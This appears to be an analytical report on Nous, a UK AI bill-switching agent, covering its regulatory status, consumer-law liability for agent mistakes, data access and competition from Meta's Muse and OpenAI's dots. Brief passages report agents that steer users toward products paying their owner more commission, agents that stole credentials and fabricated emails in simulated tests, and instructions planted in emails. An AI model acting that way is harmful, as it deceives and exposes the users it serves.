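The FCA's *How to check a firm or individual is authorised* (2023) distinguishes authorised firms from registered ones. An authorised firm meets certain standards and has permission to provide particular products and services. A registered firm also has requirements to meet, but it can't provide regulated products. Tech.eu reports that Nous is "registered" with the FCA and can therefore support regulated activities such as buying insurance, but that can't be quite right under the FCA's definitions.

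Arranging car insurance for a customer is a regulated activity. Nous therefore needs either its own authorisation or an agreement with an authorised firm that takes responsibility for its insurance work. Under such an agreement, Nous would be an appointed representative and the authorised firm would be its principal. Journalists often use "registered" loosely for both authorised firms and appointed representatives.

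The word may also refer to bank data. A company whose only regulated activity is reading customers' accounts through open banking can register with the FCA just for that. Nous has asked users to connect bank accounts since 2022, so it probably either registered this way or works under another company's permission, neither of which would allow it to sell insurance.

Canopy, a small company with an app for renters, combines these arrangements. It is an introducer appointed representative for insurance, and it gets bank data as an agent of Plaid, an authorised payment firm. But an introducer may do little more than pass customers on to an insurer or broker. Nous claims to handle the whole purchase, so it would need a broader arrangement than Canopy's.

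Tech.eu gives no permission, reference number or principal for Nous. Anyone can check for these on the Financial Services Register, the FCA's public list of firms, under Nous's legal name, Eighteen And A Half Limited. A customer whose insurance goes wrong would be in a very different position depending on what the register shows.

| Register entry | Who answers for an insurance mistake | Ombudsman and compensation scheme |
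|---|---|---|
| Authorised to arrange insurance | Nous | Both normally apply |
| Appointed representative for insurance | The principal, for work it has agreed to | Both normally apply, through the principal |
| Registered only to read bank data | Nous | Neither covers the insurance sale |
| No entry | Nous | Neither applies |

The Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between customers and financial firms. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme pays customers when a firm has gone out of business, which is useful protection when the firm is a start-up that doesn't publish its revenue. The FCA warns that customers may lose both protections if an appointed representative goes beyond what its principal has allowed. Customers of an unauthorised firm have neither protection, according to an FCA warning page (2016).

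Nous will probably need more permissions for the products it has planned. Arranging a loan to pay off credit cards is credit broking, and advising someone on which debts to clear can count as debt counselling. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) gives a similar example of an assistant that first explains household spending and later starts recommending credit. The company has to recheck its legal position whenever the agent gains a new ability, even if the agent's general purpose stays the same.

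### Bills outside the FCA's remit

FCA status has no bearing on energy, broadband or mobile deals. Ofgem licenses energy suppliers and Ofcom sets rules for telecoms providers, but a company that switches households between suppliers or providers needs no licence. Ofgem has a voluntary code for price comparison sites. The smallest businesses have had better protection than households since December 2022, when Ofgem barred suppliers from dealing with those businesses' brokers unless the brokers belonged to an approved dispute scheme.

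The government consulted in 2024 on regulating energy intermediaries. By late 2025 it had chosen Ofgem as the regulator, but the plan needed new legislation. Nous has been switching people's energy since 2023, so it would have to adapt its service to any new rules.

The Online Safety Act could also apply. The law firm Ashurst warns that an agent which gathers information from several websites and presents it to a user might count as a search engine under the Act. The provider would then have to assess the risk that users come across illegal content such as fraud. Ashurst mentions switching services among the businesses that should check. The risk looks small when Nous compares tariffs from a data feed, and larger when the agent searches the web for a plumber.

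### Answering for an agent as for an employee

General consumer law covers all of Nous's services, and the CMA enforces it. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published on 9 March 2026, tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. So Nous can't excuse a misleading recommendation by blaming the developer of its language model.

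Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, a business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and may have to compensate customers. The 10% limit therefore applies only once turnover passes £3 million. The CMA can also act faster than it used to. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide without going to court whether a company has broken the law, according to the *Joint statement on consumer protection* (2025).

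One of the CMA's worked examples is very close to Nous. A deal comparison service uses an AI agent to ask customers what they want, then finds and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The CMA expects accurate results that match the customer's request. It also expects the service to disclose clearly:

- how much of the market it has looked at and what data it searched
- how it ranks the results
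- any links with suppliers
- any other limits on the results

Nous would have to explain much more than the "standards" for value and quality on its April 2025 help page. But the example does not require it to state the commission on each deal. In the earlier energy tariff case, Nous could disclose that it has links with both suppliers without mentioning that the more expensive one pays it £30 more in commission. It is harder to say whether that would mislead by omission, and the answer depends on how much the commission affected the choice.

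The CMA also wants people to check the agent's decisions. Someone with suitable experience should regularly review how it responds to customers, look at complaints and correct problems quickly. Fixing only the cases that software flags would probably fall short of this. Checking a random sample of completed switches would come much closer.

The CMA's guidance isn't legally binding, according to the law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). A company could ignore a suggestion in the guidance and still comply with the Act, but this would be risky because the CMA also decides on the fines.

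*Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a CMA research paper published the same day, raises the concern that an agent might not be a "faithful servant". It might steer people towards products that earn its owner more, and personalisation could make this hard to notice. The CMA considers that steering or pressuring people in ways that harm them financially is likely to be unlawful. It treats errors as a separate problem, because a loyal agent can still sign someone up to the wrong contract.

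### The regulators' statements in autumn 2026

In January 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, thought personal shopping agents might arrive within five years (*AI'll get that!*). Nous was already switching people's bills, and by November Meta had launched its Muse agent in the UK. Regulators have had to explain how existing law applies to products already on sale.

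Four of them (the CMA, the FCA, the ICO and Ofcom) work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October, four days after Nous announced its funding, they published a joint DRCF statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). It covers their current work on personal agents, their plans to cooperate and how existing law applies.

*Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes the regulators' position in more detail. The regulators welcome agents that buy things and deal with businesses for their users, but warn that these agents could increase fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations. An agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it". The regulators want companies to consider how a customer gives permission, how the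 company discloses commercial interests, who is responsible for a mistake and how the customer can get it corrected.

A later DRCF report on consumers and AI cites a survey in which 66% of people trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. In another survey, 60% said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. Participants in the DRCF's work wanted to approve purchases, set spending limits and have a clear way to switch the agent off.

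On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a letter to ministers. The four regulators expect companies to meet the legal requirements before they launch an agent and to check again when they change it. They also want telecoms and financial companies, which could include some of the suppliers Nous works with, to talk to them early if they are considering deals with agent providers. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

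Loosemore's own criticism is that the government had not said how it would respond to agents that use public services for people. This gap could also affect Nous, which fills in forms for its members. The rules for shopping don't help much if an agent makes a mistake on a council tax form.

Regulators have put pressure on Meta over Muse. Meta changed its consumer terms after discussions with the CMA and agreed to a voluntary monitoring arrangement with the ICO, Legal 500 reports. The UK version can renew car insurance and chase refunds, but at launch it can't read bank statements. Meta wants to add that once it has spoken to regulators and obtained any licences it needs, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026). Nous already uses bank data, so it should have the permission that Meta is still working towards.

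The FCA added its own expectations on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Whether a business needs authorisation depends on what its agent does, so it can't avoid the requirement by calling itself a technology provider. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* lists payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may require authorisation. A regulated firm and its senior managers stay responsible even when another company supplies the AI.

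The FCA also said that a company dealing with a customer's agent, such as an insurer, should work out how it will recognise the agent, what the customer has agreed to and what the agent may do. It should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent has instructed, and what liability it would take on. A cautious insurer might refuse, and Nous would then have to hand the last step back to the member.

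### What the Mills Review recommends

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to study how AI could change personal finance by 2030. The resulting report, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), drew on a survey of more than 5,000 consumers, focus groups and evidence from firms. It found that one in five UK adults, about 11 million people, were open to AI making decisions for them. Being open to the idea is much weaker evidence of demand than using it, and demand was strongest for debt advice, pensions and investments, which are very different from broadband contracts.

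Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, describes five roles a person can have as AI takes on more of the work. Three of them fit Nous:

| Person's role | What the AI does | Equivalent at Nous |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant | Compares options and recommends one | Manual mode, in which the member makes the switch |
| Approver | Prepares an action for the person to authorise | The member approves each new contract |
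| Observer | Acts continuously within agreed limits | One permission covers every later switch |

The review uses "consultant" for the stage at which the AI advises and the person decides. As people move down the table, Mills expects questions of accuracy to give way to harder ones about consent, accountability and redress. A member who gave a general permission might reasonably argue eighteen months later that it didn't cover a two-year broadband contract, an argument that would be hard to make if they had approved the contract itself. Nous could avoid many such disputes by writing limits into the permission, such as a maximum contract length and monthly price.

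About 26% of people in the survey trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, but few realised that they would have no formal route to compensation. Nous has an advantage over these tools if its FCA status covers the sale, because a customer could then complain to the ombudsman about a bad insurance purchase.

Mills made seven recommendations. The most relevant to delegation and liability are to adapt the boundary between regulated and unregulated services, monitor the move to more autonomous systems, and build the foundations for agents that handle money. Mills found the overall framework sound, and the firms that responded mostly wanted clearer guidance on applying it. The DRCF had sounded more worried in April. According to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026), it described agents as blurring liability, consent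 and user control faster than oversight was adapting.

Both views can be right. A regulated firm remains liable for what it sells, but a customer may struggle to prove what went wrong when the firm's agent relies on an outside model that changes every few months.

The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs on 13 October that the regulator would make full use of its existing powers before asking for new ones, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The FCA plans a framework for agents covering identity, delegated authority, accountability and the execution of transactions. It also intends to extend its incident reporting rules to serious AI failures and near misses, but none of this has yet given households a new right.

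### The wrong car on the policy

Suppose a household sold its Ford in November and bought a Toyota. In January the agent copies the Ford's registration number from last year's renewal letter and buys the £540 policy from the earlier example. The household now has valid insurance for a car it doesn't own. On 3 February the driver hits another car, causing £2,400 of damage to that car and £1,800 to the Toyota.

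The driver has committed an offence, because driving without insurance is illegal regardless of whose mistake it was. The insurer agreed to cover the Ford, so it will probably refuse to pay for the Toyota. The owner of the other car can claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau, an industry fund for victims of uninsured drivers, and the bureau can then pursue the household for the £2,400.

The household's best claim is against Nous. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business must provide services with reasonable care and skill, and it can't remove that duty in its terms. A promise of "best efforts" doesn't lower the standard. Copying an old registration number without checking it would be hard to defend, because the check is simple. With the right car on the policy, the household would have paid only its £250 excess, so its loss is £2,400 + £1,800 − £250 = £3,950.

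The household might also recover the fine. In *Osman v J Ralph Moss* (1970), a broker's negligence left a motorist without valid insurance, and the Court of Appeal made the broker cover the motorist's fine and other losses. A court would have little reason to treat a broker more leniently for using software instead of a human clerk.

Free members may find a contract claim harder, since a contract normally requires each side to give something. The household's data or the commission from its switch might be enough to count as its side. Free members have an easier route through the ombudsman, whose remit doesn't depend on whether the customer paid a fee.

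A less obvious mistake can leave the household partly insured. Suppose the agent enters the right car but puts down nine years without an accident when the driver has only four. The household pays £540 for a policy that would have cost £720 with the correct answer. Under the Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012, if the mistake was careless and the insurer would still have offered cover at a higher price, it can reduce the claim in proportion to the premium. It would then pay 75% (£540 ÷ £720), or £3,000 of a £4,000 repair claim. The household loses £820, which is the £1,000 shortfall minus the £180 it saved on the premium.

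This reduction applies only if the agent was acting for the household. The Act treats an intermediary as the customer's agent unless it appears from the circumstances to be acting for the insurer. Charging the customer a fee and searching the market fairly both suggest that the intermediary works for the customer. Nous advertises both, so the insurer could probably treat Nous's carelessness as the household's own. The household would then have to recover the £820 from Nous.

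Nous would probably reply that the customer confirmed the answers. That defence is strong if the agent asked directly about accidents and the customer tapped the wrong reply, but weaker if the agent filled in 25 answers and asked for one approval at the end. Both sides need a record of what the agent showed the customer and what the customer entered, like the replayable record ClearScore keeps for credit applications.

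The household doesn't have to work out whether the language model, the fixed rules or a member of staff caused the error. If Nous is an appointed representative, its principal is responsible to the customer and can try to recover the money from Nous. Nous can make a claim against its model supplier if their contract allows it.

| What went wrong | Complain first to | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
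| Nous entered a wrong detail on a car policy | Nous or its principal | Financial Ombudsman Service, if FCA status covers the sale |
| The insurer reduced a claim unfairly | The insurer | Financial Ombudsman Service |
| Nous ordered the wrong broadband line | Nous | Small claims court |
| The provider didn't supply what Nous ordered | The provider | The provider's independent dispute scheme |
| Nous misused personal data | Nous | The ICO, or a court for compensation |

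A financial firm normally has eight weeks to give its final answer before the customer can go to the ombudsman. If the customer accepts the ombudsman's decision, it binds the firm.

The broadband case is harder for the customer, even though the sums are smaller. Suppose Nous orders a 24-month contract for a £24-a-month line that is too slow, and the household notices after two months. The cooling-off period has ended, and the remaining 22 payments total £528, although the provider may charge less than that to leave. The provider supplied what Nous ordered, so its dispute scheme can't help much. Unless Nous has joined a dispute scheme itself, the household has to decide whether a few hundred pounds is worth a court claim. Nous could fix this voluntarily by promising in its published terms to pay to put its own mistakes right.

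### Access to email and bank data

Besides bills, an inbox may hold a hospital letter, messages from a child's school and a friend's account of a divorce. When a household connects its inbox, Nous may process information about people who have never heard of the company. Legal 500 uses inbox access as an example of a feature that calls for a new legal assessment. The company has to consider what data the agent needs, the legal basis for using that data and how to inform the people affected.

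The household can't consent for the friend, so Nous would need another legal basis for using the friend's data. The most likely one is a legitimate interest in finding bills, which applies only if the friend's privacy doesn't outweigh it. Nous could argue this more easily if its software searched only for messages from known suppliers. Health information has even stricter protection, so a model that reads every email to find the few that matter would be hard to justify.

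A filter like this would also improve security, since the agent would read fewer emails from strangers who might have planted instructions in them. Criminals could still get past it by faking a supplier's address. The DRCF's March 2026 foresight paper describes simulated tests in which agents stole other users' credentials and fabricated emails, according to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026).

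The ICO expects companies to build privacy into an agent from the start and to be able to show how they comply. William Malcolm, its executive director for regulatory risk and innovation, acknowledged that agents raise some new legal questions. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026) identifies changing access permissions as a possible security risk and doubts that people can make an informed choice if nobody explains what they are authorising. Detailed guidance is due in spring 2027, so for now Nous has to apply general principles to questions the regulator is still studying.

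The ICO and CMA jointly advise people who want to try an agent to start with limited access, check what it can do without asking, and find out whether each permission is for one task or continues indefinitely. They also recommend checking whether the company can use the information to train AI. A cautious Nous member could start by uploading a single broadband bill, and connect an inbox or bank account only if the service proves useful.

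### Smart data and subscription rules

Nous would have less reason to search an inbox if suppliers had to share contract details directly. Smart data schemes require companies to send a customer's data, with permission, to a service the customer has chosen. Open banking is the established UK example. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create similar schemes in other sectors, but each needs its own regulations and technical standards. In energy, Ofgem chose the Retail Energy Code Company in 2025 to build a service where customers can manage their consent to share data.

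A scheme for broadband could prevent misread end dates, because the provider would supply the date as a data field. The CMA also sees a benefit for competition, since people who can't move their data and preferences may get stuck with the agent they first chose, much as they now get stuck with a supplier. The scheme would make it easier for Nous to serve its members, but also easier for them to leave.

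The 2024 Act also contains new rules for subscriptions such as streaming services and gyms. Companies will have to give clear information before a customer signs up, send reminders before certain payments, offer another cooling-off period after some renewals, and make it straightforward to leave. They will also have to let anyone who signed up online cancel online. In 2025 the government delayed the start until autumn 2026 at the earliest, and the rules need further regulations to bring them into force.

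Online cancellation would suit an AI agent much better than a phone line. Companies could still ask for proof that the customer authorised the agent, and the Act doesn't set out a standard way to provide it. The rules should also apply to Nous's own Premium subscription, so the company would have to send renewal reminders to its paying members.

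## Can Nous last where earlier services closed and larger rivals are arriving?

Nous would probably cope better with another energy crisis than the UK's earlier automatic switching services did, because it can also work on bills other than energy. Meta and OpenAI are a bigger danger. Within six weeks of Nous's funding announcement, both had launched general-purpose agents in the UK that can already look for cheaper household deals.

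### What happened to the earlier switchers

Automatic switching was still a small business in March 2020. Only 2% of people who changed energy supplier had used an automatic switching service, according to Which?'s *Is energy autoswitching right for you* (2020). GoCo Group, the parent of the comparison site GoCompare, owned two of the biggest services. It launched Weflip in 2018 and bought Look After My Bills for £12.5 million in July 2019, as Bdaily's *GoCompare.com group acquires energy savings concept of Dragons' Den winner* (2019) reported. At October 2026 exchange rates, that price is about the same as the $17 million Nous has just raised.

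GoCo Group's two services had 300,000 live customers between them at the end of 2019, according to its *2019 Full Year Results* (2020). GoCo counted only people who had given it full authority to switch them, and subtracted those who had left. Nous hasn't defined its count of almost 250,000 households as strictly, so GoCo's services were probably larger than Nous is now.

| Service | Started | What happened to it |
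|---|---|---|
| Flipper | 2016 | Wessex Water bought it in 2017, and it closed in September 2021 |
| Weflip | 2018 | Its customers moved to Look After My Bills around the end of 2020 |
| Look After My Bills | By early 2018 | GoCo bought it in July 2019, and it later paused energy switching |
| MoneySavingExpert's Autoswitch | September 2020 | Its later history is unclear |

Flipper's closure is the best documented. *Energy switching service exits the market* (Mavrokefalidis, 2021) reported it on 27 September 2021. Flipper blamed supplier failures and the loss of low-cost tariffs in its closing statement, quoted in Utility Week's *Autoswitching service ceases trading*. It also said that 18,000 of its customers had been with suppliers that failed. That may be more than half of its customers, since it had about 30,000 members in early 2020.

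Weflip disappeared before the crisis. Look After My Bills' *Frequently Asked Questions* told Weflip customers that they could move across with one click or cancel. The page has no date, but a customer writing for loveMONEY places the change a couple of months after the supplier Tonik collapsed in October 2020. GoCo already owned both services, so this was a merger of two brands, although the customer describes it as Look After My Bills buying a rival.

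Look After My Bills then ran out of deals. Money to the Masses' *Look After My Bills Review* described a temporary pause in its energy switching but did not date it. The pause most likely began in autumn 2021, when the big comparison sites also stopped switching. It is unclear whether automatic switching resumed.

Autoswitch needed more from the customer. Each year MoneySavingExpert emailed people a new top deal, and they had to click to confirm it before the switch went ahead. The service was free and came with £25 cashback, but it had only about a year to get established before the deals disappeared.

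### Why the cheaper deals vanished

Energy suppliers buy gas and electricity on wholesale markets, where prices soared in the second half of 2021. The price cap on default tariffs rose much more slowly, because Ofgem reset it only every six months and based it on wholesale prices from earlier in the year. From October 2021 the cap was £1,277 a year for a typical household.

Suppose a supplier buying energy that autumn needed £1,600 a year per customer to cover its costs. A customer who took a new fixed deal at that price would have paid £323 more than if they had done nothing. If the customer had joined the supplier's default tariff instead, the supplier would have lost £323. So switching saved customers nothing, and suppliers had no reason to pay anyone for bringing in new customers.

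Utility Week reported that Compare the Market, Uswitch and GoCompare had stopped comparing energy deals, and that Confused.com and MoneySuperMarket had very few left. Energy Live News' *Price comparison website switches off gas and electricity switching service* attributed GoCompare's decision to suppliers withdrawing their tariffs. The default tariff had often been the most expensive before the energy crisis, but Age UK's *Getting the best energy deal* warns readers that it could be the cheapest afterwards.

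Around 30 suppliers failed in 2021 and 2022. Automatic switching services tended to send people to companies that charged too little to survive a price shock, because those companies often had the cheapest tariffs. An industry expert told Utility Week that a significant share of the customers at failed suppliers had come through automatic switching. The customer who wrote for loveMONEY had been with Tonik for only a few months when it collapsed. After leaving Look After My Bills, they used MoneySavingExpert's Cheap Energy Club to save £67 a year by moving to Green, which failed in September 2021.

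### Do several kinds of bill protect Nous?

Flipper had nothing left to offer when energy deals disappeared, whereas Nous would still have broadband, mobile and car insurance. For the example household in the section on savings, energy accounted for £115 of a likely £365 in annual savings. The other £250 would still be available if gas prices jumped, and the agent could still handle calendars, subscriptions and tradespeople.

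This protection is only partial. A typical energy bill of £1,723 makes up 62% of the £2,765 that Nous manages for the average home, and rising energy prices are an obvious reason to join such a service. If Nous had no energy deals to offer, it would probably sign up customers more slowly, and it would lose any commission it now earns on energy.

The cap is less of a risk than it was in 2021. Ofgem now reviews it every three months, according to Age UK, so default tariffs should catch up with the market sooner. But energy deals can still stop being worthwhile without a crisis. In late November 2026, the cheapest fixed deal cost slightly more than the cap then in force.

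Nous has already been through one such period. It was six months old when Flipper closed, and it didn't announce that its switching service was live until July 2023, when competitive fixed deals were starting to return. Investors' money kept it going in the meantime. Nous could wait out another such period only if it had enough cash, and it now has far more members to serve.

Covering several bills also doesn't protect Nous from rules that reduce the loyalty penalty. The FCA's ban on price walking has already reduced what drivers can save by switching insurers. If Ofcom introduced a similar rule for broadband, households would benefit whether or not they used an agent, and Nous would have less to offer them.

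### Other specialists

The services most similar to Nous are mostly American and do somewhat different work. Butcher lists four, and BetaKit adds Orbits, a start-up based in Toronto and San Francisco whose assistant, Bit, focuses on running a home.

| Service | Main market | What it does | Who pays | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine | US | Negotiates bills, cancels subscriptions, handles refunds | Unclear | $25 million Series A |
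| ScribeUp | US | Manages recurring bills inside banking apps | Probably the banks | $13 million Series A |
| Rowan, from Rocket Money | US | Monitors spending, negotiates bills, cancels subscriptions | Probably users | Part of a larger company |
| Alfred | UK | Bundles energy, broadband, mobile and insurance | Members | Amount unclear |
| Orbits | North America | Gathers repair quotes, books tables, makes authorised purchases | Unclear | Nearly $2 million |
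| Nous | UK | Switches suppliers, cancels subscriptions, helps with family admin | Members, employers and suppliers | $27 million |

Pine and Rowan try to negotiate a lower price with the customer's current provider, while Nous mostly compares published deals and moves the customer to the best one. Rocket Money has long charged users a share of the savings it negotiates, which gives it an incentive to find savings but also to measure them generously. ScribeUp avoids the cost of attracting each household because banks offer its software to their existing customers.

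Alfred is the only one that competes directly with Nous in Britain. It covers nearly the same bills but bundles them under a single membership, so a household that joins probably gives up some choice for convenience. Its investors include Liberty Global, which owns half of Virgin Media O2, a large broadband and mobile provider. Members therefore have good reason to ask how Alfred picks their broadband, though it may treat every provider equally.

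Orbits is much smaller and further away. Its founders claim that Bit already saves users hours a week, but they have published no supporting data. Nous could keep up with the spending of any of these companies, but not with that of the companies selling general-purpose agents.

### What the general-purpose agents can do with UK bills

Meta released its Muse agent in the US in September 2026 and in the UK in late November. Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) lists searching for a cheaper energy deal and lowering a bill as example uses for the agent. OpenAI brought its agents, called dots, to the UK on 2 December. A dot can detect an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

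| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Free for most uses | Part of paid ChatGPT plans, from $20 a month in the US |
| Energy | Searches for a cheaper deal | Checks tariffs, with MoneySuperMarket as a partner |
| Broadband | Offers to lower bills | Notices a price rise and looks for a better deal |
| Car insurance | Helps with renewal | Looks for a better quote |
| Email and calendar | Yes, if connected | Yes, if connected |
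| Approval | Required for every purchase | Required for every purchase |
| Built-in payment in the UK | Link and Shop Pay | None yet, as ChatGPT Wallet is only available in the US |

Most of these are the companies' own examples of what their agents can do. Neither company has published how many UK households have changed supplier this way or how much they saved. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* describes a journalist's dot finding a German website that was taking orders for the journalist's unpublished book. A dot can therefore connect an email with something on the web, and it might spot an expiring contract the same way. But the journalist only hoped it would find a better car insurance quote at the next renewal.

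Finding a deal is easier than completing a switch. Muse's payment tools are designed for shops. Link creates a digital card for the agent to use, and Shop Pay uses details the customer has saved. British energy and broadband companies usually want a direct debit, which needs a bank account number and sort code rather than a card. Muse can fill in forms, so it might be able to set up a direct debit with the user's help.

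One of Muse's safety measures could also interrupt a switch. When someone connects an email account, Muse ignores one-time codes and password-reset links, according to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026). This makes it harder for a criminal to use the agent to take over an account. But if a supplier emails a code to confirm who is applying, users will have to enter it themselves.

Meta names 14 UK partners, mostly shops and travel companies such as Currys, Argos, Sainsbury's and Trainline. None is an energy supplier or a broadband provider. Muse can still visit energy and broadband companies' websites, but it has to work out how to use each one as it goes.

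Muse also had faults before it reached the UK. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026) cites Reuters reporting that Muse had sent a message containing random bank balances and that Meta employees had raised concerns about its performance. Most of the reported problems apparently came from a bug that Meta has since fixed.

Instinct is richer than any of the specialists but less of an immediate threat, because there is no sign yet that it switches UK bills. The San Francisco company raised $1 billion at a $10 billion valuation on 28 September, nearly 60 times what Nous announced four weeks later. Its agent offers a concierge service that makes bookings and phone calls, according to CNA's *AI agent firm Instinct raises $1 billion in latest funding round*, which would be useful for finding a plumber or cancelling a gym membership.

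### The case for the specialist

Marsh mainly argues that general-purpose assistants "don't really own the responsibility" for a household's bills. In the Butcher interview, he compared a good household agent to plumbing, because people want it to work without having to think about it. A member shouldn't have to remember that a contract is ending or ask for help at the right moment.

Nous's ability to watch for dates set it apart more clearly a year ago. OpenAI now describes dots as taking on "ongoing responsibilities", and they keep working when the user is away. Muse also works in the background and notifies the user when something changes or it needs approval. Any of these products can watch for a date, so Nous can't rely on being the only one that does.

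Nous has a stronger claim to take responsibility for the result because its staff deal with failed switches, whereas a user whose dot chooses the wrong broadband contract has to sort it out with the provider. But for most bills, Nous members can't go to an ombudsman if the company refuses to fix a mistake.

Nous also has working connections to suppliers, and can sort deals by a fixed rule that sponsored listings can't influence, unlike the browsing agents in Li and colleagues' tests. These advantages took years of tedious work on individual suppliers' systems, and a company with a billion users may not think that work worth repeating for one country.

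Nous's last advantage is regulatory permission. If it has the FCA status to arrange insurance, it can complete the sale itself. It also already uses bank data that Muse can't yet read in the UK. But a large competitor can obtain the same permissions or work with a company that has them.

### The case against

OpenAI's UK partners include MoneySuperMarket, a price-comparison site, and Checkatrade, a directory of tradespeople, according to TechRadar. MoneySuperMarket already has the supplier agreements, the tariff data and the authority to sell insurance, and OpenAI has ChatGPT's users. Together they could offer much of what Nous does without either company building it from scratch.

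A household's £46 broadband contract might end on 31 January, with its provider emailing a notice in December. A dot with access to the inbox could read the notice, look for deals and ask whether the household would like to move to one at £29. If the household agreed, the dot or a partner site would arrange the switch. The household wouldn't have to join another service or upload a bill, and Nous would have no chance to compete for the switch.

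People who have already connected their email, calendar and payment method to one agent may also not want to do it again for a company they know less well. Getting this access is one of the hardest parts of recruiting members for Nous, whereas Meta and OpenAI get it from people who wanted help with something else, such as shopping or travel.

Price adds to Nous's disadvantage. Muse is free for most uses, and a ChatGPT subscriber pays nothing extra for a dot. Nous also has a free tier, but if its two-service limit still applies, a household might reasonably question paying for a separate subscription to add a third service.

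General-purpose agents haven't reached everyone, however. OpenAI had no date for bringing dots to free accounts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. Marsh says most of Nous's users are working mothers, and many of them may not want to pay for ChatGPT. They could use Muse for free, so Muse is probably the more serious rival for Nous's usual customers.

Nous could also work with the larger agents. OpenAI lists more than 10,000 plugins, which let ChatGPT use other companies' services, and Meta offers similar connections for Muse. If Nous built such a connection, a dot could detect the expiring contract and Nous could do the harder work of carrying out the switch. This would bring in customers cheaply, but OpenAI could send the same request to MoneySuperMarket, and the household might never learn that Nous was involved. Nous would lose the direct relationship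 with customers that Marsh wants.

### Reaching members through a rival's app

Nous members can use the agent through WhatsApp, one of the company's main channels for talking to customers. Meta owns WhatsApp and also runs Muse, a competing product that works there too.

Meta has already used its control of WhatsApp to exclude other AI assistants. In October 2025 it announced a ban on other companies' general-purpose chatbots, which took effect on 15 January 2026. OpenAI had reported that 50 million people used ChatGPT through WhatsApp (Kirkwood, 2026, *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law*). Microsoft withdrew its assistant, Copilot, on the day the ban began. Microsoft explained in *Copilot is leaving WhatsApp and other messaging apps* that users couldn't take their conversations with them because they had used Copilot there without logging in.

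Competition authorities in Italy and Brazil soon won exemptions. In March Meta let assistants back in across the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) but charged them for each message. The European Commission considered the fee as bad as a ban. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access while it investigates whether the company has abused a dominant position, according to the Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026).

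Meta said it would appeal. It called the order "regulatory over-reach" that gives some of the world's largest companies a paid product for free, according to The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026). The Commission's full decision rejected Meta's earlier arguments that assistants don't need WhatsApp and that they strain its systems, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The order lasts until the case ends or June 2029 at the latest, The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition, orders WhatsApp access restored for AI* reports.

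None of this applies in the UK. Meta allows other companies' general-purpose assistants on WhatsApp only where the law requires it to, and its *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) doesn't list the UK among those places.

| Market | Can other companies offer a general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp? | Does Meta charge for its replies? |
|---|---|---|
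| EEA countries | Yes | Not since 13 May 2026 |
| Brazil | Yes | Yes |
| Türkiye | Yes | No |
| UK | No | Does not apply |

Nous probably complies with this rule. Meta says it designed the business version of WhatsApp for companies to talk to their customers, and a bill-switching company that answers its members there fits that description. Nous was still offering WhatsApp in October 2026, nine months after the ban began.

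But the ban's boundary is vague. It applies when AI is the "primary functionality" on offer, according to Digital Watch's *Meta changes WhatsApp terms to block third-party AI assistants*, and Nous calls its product an AI agent. An agent that switches energy tariffs is clearly a specialist, but Nous is moving towards one that also keeps the family calendar, fills in forms and books appointments, which looks more like a general assistant. Meta could decide that the ban covers Nous without changing its terms.

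The ban may even help Nous for now. OpenAI can't offer ChatGPT or dots on WhatsApp in the UK, so Nous has fewer competitors in an app that many families use every day. Muse still competes with Nous there, and it is the rival Nous most needs to watch.

A UK competition case could change the rules, but none is under way on this point. On 30 October the CMA opened an investigation into Meta's terms for businesses, focusing on whether Meta can take content from companies' websites and use it for its own products, including AI (*Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta's commercial terms*, 2026). The CMA could impose wider rules if it gave Meta "strategic market status", a legal label for the most powerful digital companies. Its board will consider the next candidates for that status in spring 2027, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *CMA investigates Meta's commercial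 terms*.

Meta also sets what Nous pays to use WhatsApp. Since 1 October 2026 it has charged businesses for replies to customers after the first 1,000 a month from each phone number, according to Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026). This includes replies that another company's AI writes. If Nous sent four replies a month to each of 250,000 households, at an assumed 2 cents each, it would pay about $20,000 a month, or $240,000 a year. Nous could afford that, but Meta can change the rates every quarter with a month's notice.

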